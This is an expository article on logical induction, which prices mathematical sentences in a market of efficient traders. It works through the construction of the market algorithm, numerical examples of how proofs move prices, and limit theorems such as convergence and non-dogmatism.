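# Logical induction: how proven sentences shape the prices of unproven ones

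## The market model: sentences, prices, proofs and traders

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as arithmetic, and revising them as proofs arrive. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the method as a kind of stock market in which each sentence is a stock. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day serves as the sentence's probability that day. Such a market is a logical inductor if no efficient trading rule can make unlimited profit from it at limited risk.

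When somebody proves a sentence, its shares become easy to value. The proof can also change the value of shares in logically related sentences. For example, a proof that exactly one of two sentences is true fixes the combined value of their shares without settling which one is true. The prices of unproven sentences therefore respond to proofs of other sentences, though how quickly and how widely is much less obvious.

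### Certainty about the digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we are unsure of. If the input depends on a coin toss that we did not see, our uncertainty is empirical, and we can remove it only by looking at the coin. We may also know the input but not have done the computation, for example if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They call this logical uncertainty, and we can remove it by thinking more, without any new observation of the world.

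Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the digit is in fact a 7, then 1+1=2 implies φ, in the sense that φ is true whenever 1+1=2 is. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If the digit is something else, the same argument applies to "not φ", so the probability of φ must be 0. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give φ a probability of about 10%, which breaks the law in either case.

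Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, puts the difficulty in terms of three axioms. An assignment of probabilities P is coherent if

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a sentence true by logic alone;
- equivalent sentences have equal probabilities;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any two sentences φ and ψ.

Once we take the axioms of arithmetic as given, every theorem is equivalent to ⊤ and so has probability 1, however long its shortest proof. A coherent assignment can therefore represent uncertainty only about sentences that the axioms leave undecided, which excludes claims about a particular digit of π. This problem has been known since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good recognized it.

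### Betting arguments and Hacking's repair

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the best-known defence of coherence, which is based on bets. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) states its starting point: someone with degree of belief p in a claim should pay any amount below p × S dollars for a bet that returns S dollars if the claim is true. For example, someone who is 70% confident of rain should pay $6.49 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains. Anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will then accept some set of bets, called a Dutch book, that together lose money in every possible world.

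"Every possible world" normally means every logically possible world, and π has the same digits in all of them. If a bookmaker has computed the digit and a bettor has not, the bookmaker can therefore sell the bettor a bet that is sure to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the standard far too strong, since one logical fact that the bookmaker knows and the bettor does not is enough for a Dutch book. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, dating from 1967) opens with the related complaint that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

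Hacking's remedy was to weaken the test for limited reasoners by counting only the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out. Pettigrew develops the idea with three sentences A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Someone who has not noticed this must consider eight worlds, one for each combination of true and false, and no degrees of belief expose her to a Dutch book. Once she notices that C is "A or B", four worlds remain. Her belief in C must now be at least as strong as her belief in A and her belief in B, and no stronger than the two added together. If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, three worlds remain and her belief in C must equal the sum. The constraints tighten as she learns because a Dutch book only has to make her lose in the worlds that remain.

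Logical induction keeps this picture of shrinking possibilities. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that proposals to relax the laws of probability until somebody has proved the relevant implication don't specify what the probabilities should be before then. In Pettigrew's eight-world stage, any numbers are allowed, including ones that ignore an obvious pattern in earlier results. The market model fills part of this gap by letting the bookmaker return every day. A bookmaker who has spotted a pattern can bet on it before the proofs arrive and collect afterwards, which pushes prices to reflect the pattern early.

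### Theories, published lists and plausible worlds

A theory Γ is a fixed set of axioms used to prove sentences. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, but the axioms of set theory would also work. Because arithmetic can describe computations, a sentence can also state what a program will output on a given input. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, the sentence φ states that an opponent in a game will cooperate.

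Proofs enter the market through a deductive process, a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of proven sentences each day and never withdraws one. The full list on day n is written Dₙ, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. It resembles an official database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. For example, Dₙ could be the set of all theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters.

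The list comes without explanations. If we number the indivisible sentences of arithmetic, we may learn on a given day only that sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true and that sentence 8,517 is false. The entries don't have to be theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of the indivisible sentences could stand for bits in a webcam image, with others reserved for mathematics. The same market would then price observations and theorems together, treating each observation as another established sentence.

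A plausible world on day n is an assignment W that gives every sentence a value of true (1) or false (0), obeys propositional logic, and makes everything in Dₙ true. Propositional logic covers only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. It treats a basic equation, or a sentence that begins "there is an x such that", as a single unit and ignores its inner structure. A plausible world can therefore be mathematically impossible. For example, until Dₙ rules this out, the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 in some plausible world. The standard is deliberately weak because a limited reasoner can check a finite part of a world against a finite list like Dₙ, but can't tell whether a world agrees with all of Γ.

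A deductive process is complete for Γ if the worlds that survive every day's list are exactly the worlds that agree with Γ. Given such a process, and a consistent theory, every sentence has one of three statuses on a given day:

- **Resolved.** All plausible worlds agree on it. It need not be on the list itself: if the list contains "φ or ψ" and "not φ", then ψ is resolved.
- **Pending.** Γ proves or refutes it, but plausible worlds still disagree. A pending sentence resolves on some finite day, because propositional logic never needs more than finitely many entries of the list to reach a conclusion.
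- **Independent.** Γ neither proves nor refutes it, so plausible worlds disagree about it for ever. The sentence that states the consistency of PA is independent of PA, as Kurt Gödel showed.

One can test whether a sentence is resolved by checking every way of making the list true and seeing whether the sentence always has the same truth value. This test always finishes but may be very slow. In one of their proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues give a trader a faster version that stops after a limited number of steps and treats the sentence as "maybe open" if it has found no answer. This trader may therefore discover a resolution some time after it happens. Telling a pending sentence from an independent one is harder, because no general procedure can do it for PA. A trader who buys a share in an unresolved sentence may never receive a payout.

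### Prices and trading rules

The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is a rational number between 0 and 1. A market is any computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The listed price can be thought of as the price at which a market maker has to buy and sell a sentence. The prices record what a reasoner explicitly believes on each day, as opposed to what she could work out with more effort. For example, most people know at once that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

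A trader is a rule that turns each day's price history into orders. For day n it has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket stands for one share of a sentence, bought at the day's price. The factor ξ in front of it is the number of shares, and a negative number means a sale. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents each. It also sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents each and one share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, a net cash outflow of $2.47.

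The position's value depends on the world. If the list already contains "1+1=2", the four shares are worth $4 and the three that the trader sold cost it nothing. The remaining sale costs it $1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The trader is therefore ahead by 53 cents in worlds where the conjecture is true and by $1.53 in worlds where it is false.

The number of shares a trader buys or sells may depend on the prices, but it must do so continuously. A rule that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one is not allowed, because its order jumps at 50 cents. A rule that tapers its orders to nothing as the price approaches 50 cents is allowed. Continuity is required because the day's prices and trades depend on each other, and if orders could jump, there may be no prices consistent with the trades they lead to.

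The last condition is that a trader must be efficiently computable. This means that some program writes down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Polynomial time is only a convenient choice. A stricter limit would give a market that is faster to compute but, as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, "dumber".

A trader can make money without any information about what a sentence φ means. For example, one simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in amounts equal to the difference in price.

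### Exploitation in two examples

Add up all of a trader's cash and shares through day n and value them in a plausible world W, at $1 for each share of a sentence true in W and nothing for the rest. The result is the trader's worth in that world, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). A trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, W is any plausible world on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In words, there is a fixed sum that the trader never stands to lose more than, on any day and in any plausible world, while its possible gains pass every limit.

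Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. After n days the trader has paid n × $0.50 and holds n shares. Suppose also that the sentence first appears on the list on day 100. On day 99 the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader is down $49.50. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by $50 on day 100, by $500 on day 1,000, and by 50 cents more each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its profit grows without limit while its loss never exceeds $49.50.

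The same purchases would not exploit a market that held an independent sentence at 50 cents. A world in which the sentence is false would always remain plausible, so the trader's possible loss would grow by 50 cents a day without limit. This might suggest that proofs can correct only the prices of sentences that are eventually proved or disproved.

The other example shows why that is wrong. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all.

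| World | Ten shares of φ | Ten shares of ψ | Portfolio | Gain after the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | $10 | $10 | $20 | $15 |
| only φ true | $10 | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| only ψ true | $0 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| neither true | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

At first all four kinds of world may be plausible, and the trader could lose its $5. Then the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", which rules out the worlds in the bottom row. The portfolio is worth at least $10 in every remaining plausible world. Neither sentence ever resolves, so no single share is ever certain to pay. The gain is still certain, because exploitation is defined by the value of the whole portfolio in each plausible world, whether or not individual shares have paid out.

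If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and add at least $5 to its worth each time. A market that no efficient trader exploits therefore cannot keep offering them. Buying both φ and ψ costs 50 cents, but the pair is worth at least $1, so their combined price must rise to at least $1 in the long run. This is Pettigrew's constraint again, that belief in "A or B" may not exceed the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, applied here to prices. Prices of 20 and 80 cents would satisfy it, as would 70 and 30. A proof that bears only on the pair does not determine the individual prices, which depend on what else the traders can find out.

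The trader can also buy sentences of the form "φ or ψ" before the process publishes them, if it has a good method for guessing which ones will appear. It can keep its outstanding purchases small and collect its profits as the process publishes the sentences it bought.

### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues define a market as satisfying the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor over the process. If the process is complete for Γ, the market is also a logical inductor over Γ.

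"Logical Induction" proves, as its main theorem, that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. The market can be chosen so that only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day. It follows that there is a computable logical inductor over any theory whose axioms a program can list, including PA and set theory. The proof constructs the market by setting each day's prices so that a weighted pool of traders cannot exploit it.

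Yuan describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. Ramsey and de Finetti's standard rules out even a single sure loss, but the criterion allows any finite loss. A market can still be a logical inductor if a trader takes a million dollars from it and then stops. The criterion also covers only traders that can work out their orders in polynomial time. Because it concerns only what happens over all days together, it does not determine any particular price on any particular day.

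Even after a sentence is published as proven, the definition of a market does not require its price to be 1. The price of "1+1=2" may be 50 cents on the day the process publishes it, and still 50 cents the day after. But publication rules out the plausible worlds in which the sentence is false, so every share bought at that price is a sure profit. Since this cannot continue indefinitely in a logical inductor, traders push the price to 1 in the limit by buying shares, just as they raise the combined price of φ and ψ.

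A proof affects the price of its own sentence and the prices of still-undecided sentences through the same process. This process makes individual price changes hard to follow, because each depends on a population of trading rules. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way their inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent", and they leave room for a more principled account of how a single inference changes a probability.

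## How the market is computed, with a worked example

The algorithm behind the existence theorem has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. Each day, TradingFirm combines a growing number of efficient traders into one large trader. The day's prices aren't set yet, so TradingFirm writes the combined order as a formula with the prices as unknowns. MarketMaker then finds prices at which that order can earn at most a tiny amount. Inside TradingFirm, Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose.

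Any effect that a proof of φ has on the price of a linked sentence ψ must come from trading, because the algorithm contains no instruction to raise the price of ψ after φ is proven. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties they want from a reasoner about logic, and say they designed logical inductors to satisfy only two of them directly: a computer can run the method, and no efficient betting strategy can exploit it. The other ten follow from these two. We can work out the effect of a proof by hand in a market with two sentences and three traders.

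### Prices at which a trader cannot gain

Take a single trader and any set of prices V for the sentences it trades. Let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ that it orders at those prices, with a negative number for a sale. MarketMaker is based on a map that turns V into new prices:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The map raises the price of whatever the trader would buy, lowers the price of whatever it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but the map's only purpose is to pick out the prices that it leaves unchanged. At such prices, one of the following is true of each sentence:

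- the trader orders no shares of it;
- the trader buys it, and its price is $1;
- the trader sells it, and its price is $0.

A share bought for $1 never pays out more than $1, and a share sold for nothing brings in no money. The trader therefore can't make a profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Such prices always exist because every continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was (Brouwer's fixed point theorem). With one sentence, the cube is the interval from 0 to 1. The graph of the map starts on or above the diagonal, ends on or below it, and has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, which is a fixed point. With k sentences, a set of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the theorem still holds.

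The one-sentence case closely resembles a game in the theory of forecasting. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) describe a gambler, Skeptic, who bets against the probabilities that Forecaster announces. Skeptic must say in advance how much he would bet at each probability, and the amount must vary continuously with the probability. Forecaster then picks a probability at which the bet is zero. If there is none, Skeptic bets in the same direction at every probability, and Forecaster announces 1 if Skeptic always buys and 0 if he always sells. In either case, Skeptic's capital cannot grow, whatever the outcome. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves the same for forecasts of many quantities at once, which is closer to what MarketMaker needs. More recently, *Market Logic I* describes a market maker that predicts the day's combined orders perfectly and sets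 prices that leave it no risk of loss. The construction uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's.

Finding the prices is harder than showing that they exist. For a single probability, Vovk and colleagues cut the interval in half ten times, each time keeping the half that must contain a zero. MarketMaker has to set many prices at once, and the exact prices may be irrational. The market can list only rational prices, so MarketMaker approximates them. The trader's gain changes continuously with the prices, so rational prices close enough to the exact ones keep the gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. MarketMaker goes through every possible list of rational prices, calculates the trader's gain under every combination of true and false for the sentences in the order, and stops at the first list for which the gain never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Brouwer's theorem guarantees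 that the search ends, but it may take a long time.

A trader facing MarketMaker can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third and so on. Its total gain therefore never reaches $1, even if it trades forever.

MarketMaker tests all combinations of true and false, including those that a published proof has already ruled out. It doesn't use the list of proven sentences, so a proof can't directly affect the prices it sets. It gives a price of 0 to any sentence that is not in the day's order. A sentence and its negation may both have a price of 0 until some trader starts trading them.

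### A sentence about its own price

Orders that jump are banned because Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader could use the forbidden rule on χ, buying one share when the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. If the price is 40 cents, χ is true and the trader gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, χ is false and the trader again gains 60 cents. The trader would profit at any price, and the adjustment map has no fixed point because it sends every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0.

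If the order instead changes steadily from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one share at 51 cents, the trader neither buys nor sells at 50 cents, and MarketMaker chooses that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction to mean that a trader sees prices only to finite precision, so a small enough change in price barely affects how much it buys or sells.

Vovk and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in forecasting, where it goes back to a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid. In his example, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast looks badly wrong. When the method of Vovk and colleagues is applied to this case, its forecasts approach 50%. They are still on the wrong side each time, but no continuous test can distinguish 49.99% from 50.01% sharply enough to profit from the error.

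### Limiting a trader's losses

MarketMaker can set prices that prevent one trader from exploiting the market, but the algorithm has to prevent all efficiently computable traders from doing so. Adding their orders together and giving MarketMaker the sum isn't enough. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $1 a day, the sum gains nothing, so MarketMaker could output those prices even though the first trader is exploiting the market.

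Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars. On day n it multiplies the trader's order Tₙ by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

1 / max(1, loss on today's order in W / money left in W).

The money left in W is b plus the trader's worth in W after yesterday. For example, suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and has already lost 90 cents in some world. If today's order could lose another 40 cents in that world, Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size, so that it can lose only the remaining 10 cents. If the trader's losses would stay within the budget in every plausible world, Budgeter doesn't change the order. The multiplier depends continuously on the day's prices, so MarketMaker can handle the reduced order like any other.

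Budgeter also cancels all of a trader's later orders once the trader's worth, computed without any cuts, has reached −b or less in a world that was plausible at the time. The cancellation stands even if a later proof rules out that world. Budgeter therefore reduces at most one order per trader. An order needs reducing only if at full size it would take the trader below −b, and Budgeter then cancels every later order.

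Budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that checks anything against the list of proven sentences, though an individual trader may also compute parts of the list for itself if it can do so fast enough. A new entry on the list removes plausible worlds, which can loosen Budgeter's limits on a trader but never tighten them. So a proof never directly causes Budgeter to cut off a trader who bet against the proven sentence. That trader already stood to lose in the worlds where the sentence is true. The proof helps traders who bet on the sentence, because it removes the worlds in which they would have lost money.

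### The firm and the profit cap

TradingFirm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard trick of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and running each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order within that limit, it trades nothing that day. The resulting list includes every efficient trader and no inefficient ones.

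Trader k joins the firm on day k. It joins as infinitely many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, because there is no way to know in advance how much it will need to risk. The firm multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by a weight of 2^−(k+b). For trader 1, the weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The firm can calculate the sum of all the copies' orders because a trader can have lost only a limited amount by day n, and all copies with budgets larger than that amount place identical orders.

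MarketMaker receives the firm's order and finds the day's prices. From this we can derive a limit on every trader's profits. Consider the copy of trader k with budget b, and let B be its worth on some day in some plausible world. The firm's worth is 2^−(k+b) × B plus the weighted worth of all the other copies.

Because of MarketMaker, the firm's worth is always below $1. The other copies may be losing money, but a copy with budget b′ never loses more than b′. Their weighted losses therefore come to at most

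(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2.

The first bracket adds up the weights over all traders, and the second adds up the weighted budgets. Hence 2^−(k+b) × B − 2 < 1, which gives

B < 3 × 2^(k+b).

For trader 10 with a budget of $1, the cap is 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144. For trader 100 with the same budget, it is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The cap is very loose, and so is the limit it places on how many pricing errors a trader can profit from, but it is finite for every trader.

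It follows that a logical inductor exists. If some efficient trader exploited the market, there would be a budget that it never used up, so Budgeter would not change the trades of the copy with that budget. From day k onward this copy would make the same trades as the original, and the trades it missed before day k could change its worth by only a fixed amount. Its gains would then be unlimited, which the cap rules out.

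### Three traders and two sentences

Suppose the deductive process has just published φ and "φ implies ψ". It has not published ψ itself, but ψ is true in every plausible world, so in the terms used earlier it is resolved. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of ψ. There are three traders:

- A believer in φ buys 1 − p shares of φ.
- An arbitrageur acts when φ costs more than ψ. It buys max(0, p − q) shares of ψ and sells the same number of shares of φ.
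- A stubborn trader behaves as if ψ were worth 30 cents. It buys c × (0.3 − q) shares of ψ, so it sells when q is above 0.3. The number c sets its size relative to the others.

Without the arbitrageur, the believer would push φ to $1, but ψ would stay at 30 cents because no trader would link the two prices. The stubborn trader would lose nothing, since it doesn't trade when ψ is at 30 cents. MarketMaker would keep these prices forever, even though the published sentences imply ψ.

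With the arbitrageur in the market, MarketMaker needs prices at which the three orders cancel out. For φ this requires 1 − p = p − q, and for ψ it requires p − q = c × (q − 0.3). Solving the two equations gives

p = (1 + 1.3c) / (1 + 2c) and q = (1 + 0.6c) / (1 + 2c).

| Size c of the stubborn trader | Price of φ | Price of ψ | Shares of ψ it sells per day | Its loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
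| 1 | 0.767 | 0.533 | 0.233 | 10.9 cents |
| 0.1 | 0.942 | 0.883 | 0.058 | 0.7 cents |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.007 | 0.01 cents |

When c = 1, the arbitrageur has raised the price of ψ from 30 to 53 cents and lowered the price of φ from $1 to 77 cents, even though φ is on the published list. Disagreement about a consequence of a proven sentence can therefore hold down the price of the proven sentence, at least for a while.

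MarketMaker has to search for a fixed point like this one because applying the adjustment map repeatedly may not reach it. If we start with both sentences at 50 cents, the map gives $1 for φ and 30 cents for ψ. Applying it again gives 30 cents for φ and $1 for ψ, and after that it alternates between these two pairs of prices forever.

Every share of φ or ψ is now certain to be worth $1. The stubborn trader sells 0.233 shares of ψ a day at 53.3 cents, losing 46.7 cents per share, or 10.9 cents a day. The believer and the arbitrageur each gain half of this. If the stubborn trader has a budget of $1, it has lost 98 cents after nine days. On the tenth day Budgeter limits its loss to the last 2 cents, and the prices that balance the reduced order are exactly 90 cents for φ and 80 cents for ψ. From the eleventh day it no longer trades, and both prices are $1.

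### The same orders without the proof of φ

To isolate what the proof of φ contributes, suppose the process has published only "φ implies ψ". The traders place the same orders as before, with c = 1, so the prices start out the same. The gains now depend on which world is the true one:

| World | Believer in φ | Arbitrageur | Stubborn trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | +5.4 cents | +5.4 cents | −10.9 cents |
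| only ψ true | −17.9 cents | +28.8 cents | −10.9 cents |
| both false | −17.9 cents | +5.4 cents | +12.4 cents |

The arbitrageur gains at least 5.4 cents a day in every plausible world. It needs only the published implication and has no opinion about φ. The believer, however, now stands to lose 17.9 cents a day if φ is false, and Budgeter counts this against it even though nobody has refuted φ. If the believer and the stubborn trader have $1 each, the believer runs out first:

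| Day | φ published: prices of φ and ψ | φ not published: prices of φ and ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.767 and 0.533 | 0.767 and 0.533 |
| 6 | 0.767 and 0.533 | 0.633 and 0.467 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.767 and 0.533 | at most 0.30, and 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.90 and 0.80 | at most 0.30, and 0.30 |
| 11 onward | 1 and 1 | at most 0.30, and 0.30 |

All three traders follow the same rules in both columns. Publishing φ makes the believer's bet safe, so the believer is still trading when the stubborn trader runs out of money, and the arbitrageur passes the believer's demand on to ψ. If the process doesn't publish φ, the believer drops out on the seventh day and ψ falls back to 30 cents. The arbitrageur still keeps φ from costing more than ψ, as the implication requires. Any price of φ below ψ's balances the orders, and MarketMaker would take the first one its search found.

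The believer exits early here partly because it has a single $1 budget. In the full firm, its copies with larger budgets would still be trading and could profit if a proof of φ arrived later.

### From the example to the full firm

The stubborn trader also stays in the full firm after losing its first dollar. Its $1 copy stops, but the other copies carry on, and together they have half the original weight. Losing a second dollar halves the weight again. (These are the dollars the trader would lose on its own orders, before the firm multiplies the orders by the weights.) If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both published, and the stubborn trader begins with the same total weight as each of the others, c goes from 1 to 1/2, then 1/4 and so on. The trader takes about nine, eight and nine days to lose its first three dollars. It takes about 13, 21 and 37 days to lose the next three, because ψ is then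 close to $1 and each sale loses less. After roughly 100 days, c is 1/64 and ψ costs about 98 cents. The price keeps moving toward $1, but each halving of the remaining gap takes about twice as long as the one before.

The winning traders' weights don't change. The believer and the arbitrageur gain influence only because opposing orders shrink, or because their own rules increase their orders as their worth grows.

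The example also assumes that the right traders are there from the beginning. In the full algorithm, the firm trades on day n with at most the first n traders on its list. An arbitrageur for this pair of sentences is on the list, since a very short program can describe it, but it may be far down. It would then join late and with a tiny weight, and until then the implication might have no effect on the price of ψ. Some other traders would work out that ψ follows from the published sentences and buy it directly. If we add one that buys 1 − q shares of ψ to the example with c = 1, the prices rise to 86 cents for φ and 72 cents for ψ on the first day. Others would trade both sentences against hundreds of further ones, each with its own links and stubborn traders, making the equations too complex to solve by hand.

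The profit cap still applies with the other traders in the market. Once the process has published "φ implies ψ", the arbitrageur gains at least (p − q)² dollars in every plausible world on each day that φ costs more than ψ. If the arbitrageur is trader k with a budget of $1, it can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars, so the squares of the daily gaps must have a finite sum. The amount by which φ costs more than ψ must therefore shrink to zero, whatever the other traders do and whether or not anyone ever proves φ.

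## Limit theorems: final prices of settled and never-settled sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in any logical inductor, the price of every sentence φ approaches a single number, written P∞(φ). This doesn't follow from the fact that φ's price can't stay above ψ's, since both prices could still drift up and down together forever. The final prices show how much proofs can affect prices given unlimited time.

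### Why every price settles

Suppose the price of φ never settled. Then it would forever keep falling below one level, say 40 cents, and rising above a higher one, say 60 cents. A trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it the next time the price rose above 60, never holding more than one share. Each round trip would earn at least 20 cents. The trader's profit would grow without limit, and the most it could lose is the 40 cents it paid for one worthless share, so it would exploit the market.

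Orders must be continuous in the prices, so the real trader adjusts them gradually as the price changes. For example, it can buy a full share at 40 cents or less and part of a share between 40 and 45 cents, and phase in its sales between 55 and 60 cents. Each share it buys and later sells then earns at least 10 cents.

This trader needs no information about φ and doesn't depend on the deductive process publishing anything, so the argument covers independent sentences as well as theorems. The argument also limits the number of price swings in the market that the algorithm constructs. If the trader is the tenth on the firm's list, its copy with a $1 budget can never be more than $6,144 ahead, which allows about 61,000 round trips. But those trips can take any length of time, so we can't tell from the limit when the price will settle.

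### Final prices as probabilities

Final prices must also be consistent with one another. The table lists four possible inconsistencies and, for each, a trader that would profit from it. In the last two rows, φ and ψ are sentences that Γ proves cannot both be true.

| Fault in the final prices | What the trader does each day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem stays at 90 cents | Buys a share of it | 10 cents |
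| A refuted sentence stays at 10 cents | Sells a share of it | 10 cents |
| φ stays at 30 cents, ψ at 25, "φ or ψ" at 60 | Sells "φ or ψ", buys φ and ψ | 5 cents |
| φ stays at 30 cents, ψ at 25, "φ or ψ" at 50 | Buys "φ or ψ", sells φ and ψ | 5 cents |

In the third row, the trader receives 60 cents and pays 55. If φ or ψ is true, one of the trader's shares pays $1, and the trader owes $1 on the share of "φ or ψ" that it sold. If neither is true, all three shares are worthless. The trader keeps the 5 cents either way, even if φ and ψ never resolve.

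Each trader waits until the relevant fact has resolved and the prices are close to their final values. A particular sentence resolves on a particular day, so the trader's program can contain that day's number. Perhaps nobody knows the number, but the criterion covers every efficient program, including those nobody could identify in advance.

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that prices without these faults form a probability measure over the completions of Γ. A completion is a consistent theory that contains Γ's axioms and proves or refutes every sentence in the language. PA has infinitely many completions, because each independent sentence can be true or false in a completion. The measure gives weight to sets of completions, and the final price of φ is the weight of the set of completions in which φ is true. Theorems are true in every completion, so their prices converge to $1, while the prices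 of refuted sentences converge to $0. If φ provably implies ψ, the final price of φ is at most that of ψ, because ψ is true in every completion in which φ is true.

Independent sentences get whatever weight the measure gives them, so proofs constrain their final prices only through logical relations. Some relations force two prices to be equal. PA proves that its own consistency is equivalent to Gödel's sentence "this sentence has no proof in PA", so these two independent sentences end up at the same price. Other relations don't constrain the final price at all. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) opens with the question of how much confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) should rise after Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed bound. The conjecture implies Zhang's result, so its final price can't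 be higher than that of Zhang's result. But the price of Zhang's result goes to $1, and no price exceeds $1 anyway. Any boost that the conjecture gets from Zhang's proof must come from what traders do in the meantime.

Like logical inductors, an algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 has coherent final prices. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of their market is that its prices become reasonable early, often long before the proofs arrive.

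### Why an independent sentence never ends at 0 or 1

A market could be coherent and still price an independent sentence φ at 0 forever, because some probability measures give no weight to the completions in which φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a trader that starts with one dollar. It spends 50 cents when the price of φ falls below 50 cents, 25 cents when it falls below 25, 12.5 cents when it falls below 12.5, and so on. Each purchase buys at least one share.

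| Purchases made | Total spent | Gain in worlds where φ is true | Loss in worlds where φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | at least $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.75 | at least $1.25 | $0.75 |
| 3 | $0.875 | at least $2.125 | $0.875 |
| 10 | $0.999 | at least $9.00 | $0.999 |

If the price of φ went to 0, the trader would keep buying forever. Since Γ doesn't refute φ, there are always plausible worlds in which φ is true, and the trader's worth in those worlds would grow without bound. It would never risk more than $1, so it would exploit the market. The final price must therefore be above 0. The same trader applied to "not φ" shows that the final price of φ is below $1 unless Γ proves φ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

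Halving the stakes is essential because it limits the possible loss, whereas daily purchases at 50 cents would not. If φ is independent, the trader will never receive a payout, so its profit exists only in the valuation of its holdings.

Non-dogmatism applies only to final prices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we could take a logical inductor, set every price to $0 on the 23rd day, and still have a logical inductor. A sentence may be priced at $0 or $1 for any finite number of days without a proof, as long as its price doesn't stay there.

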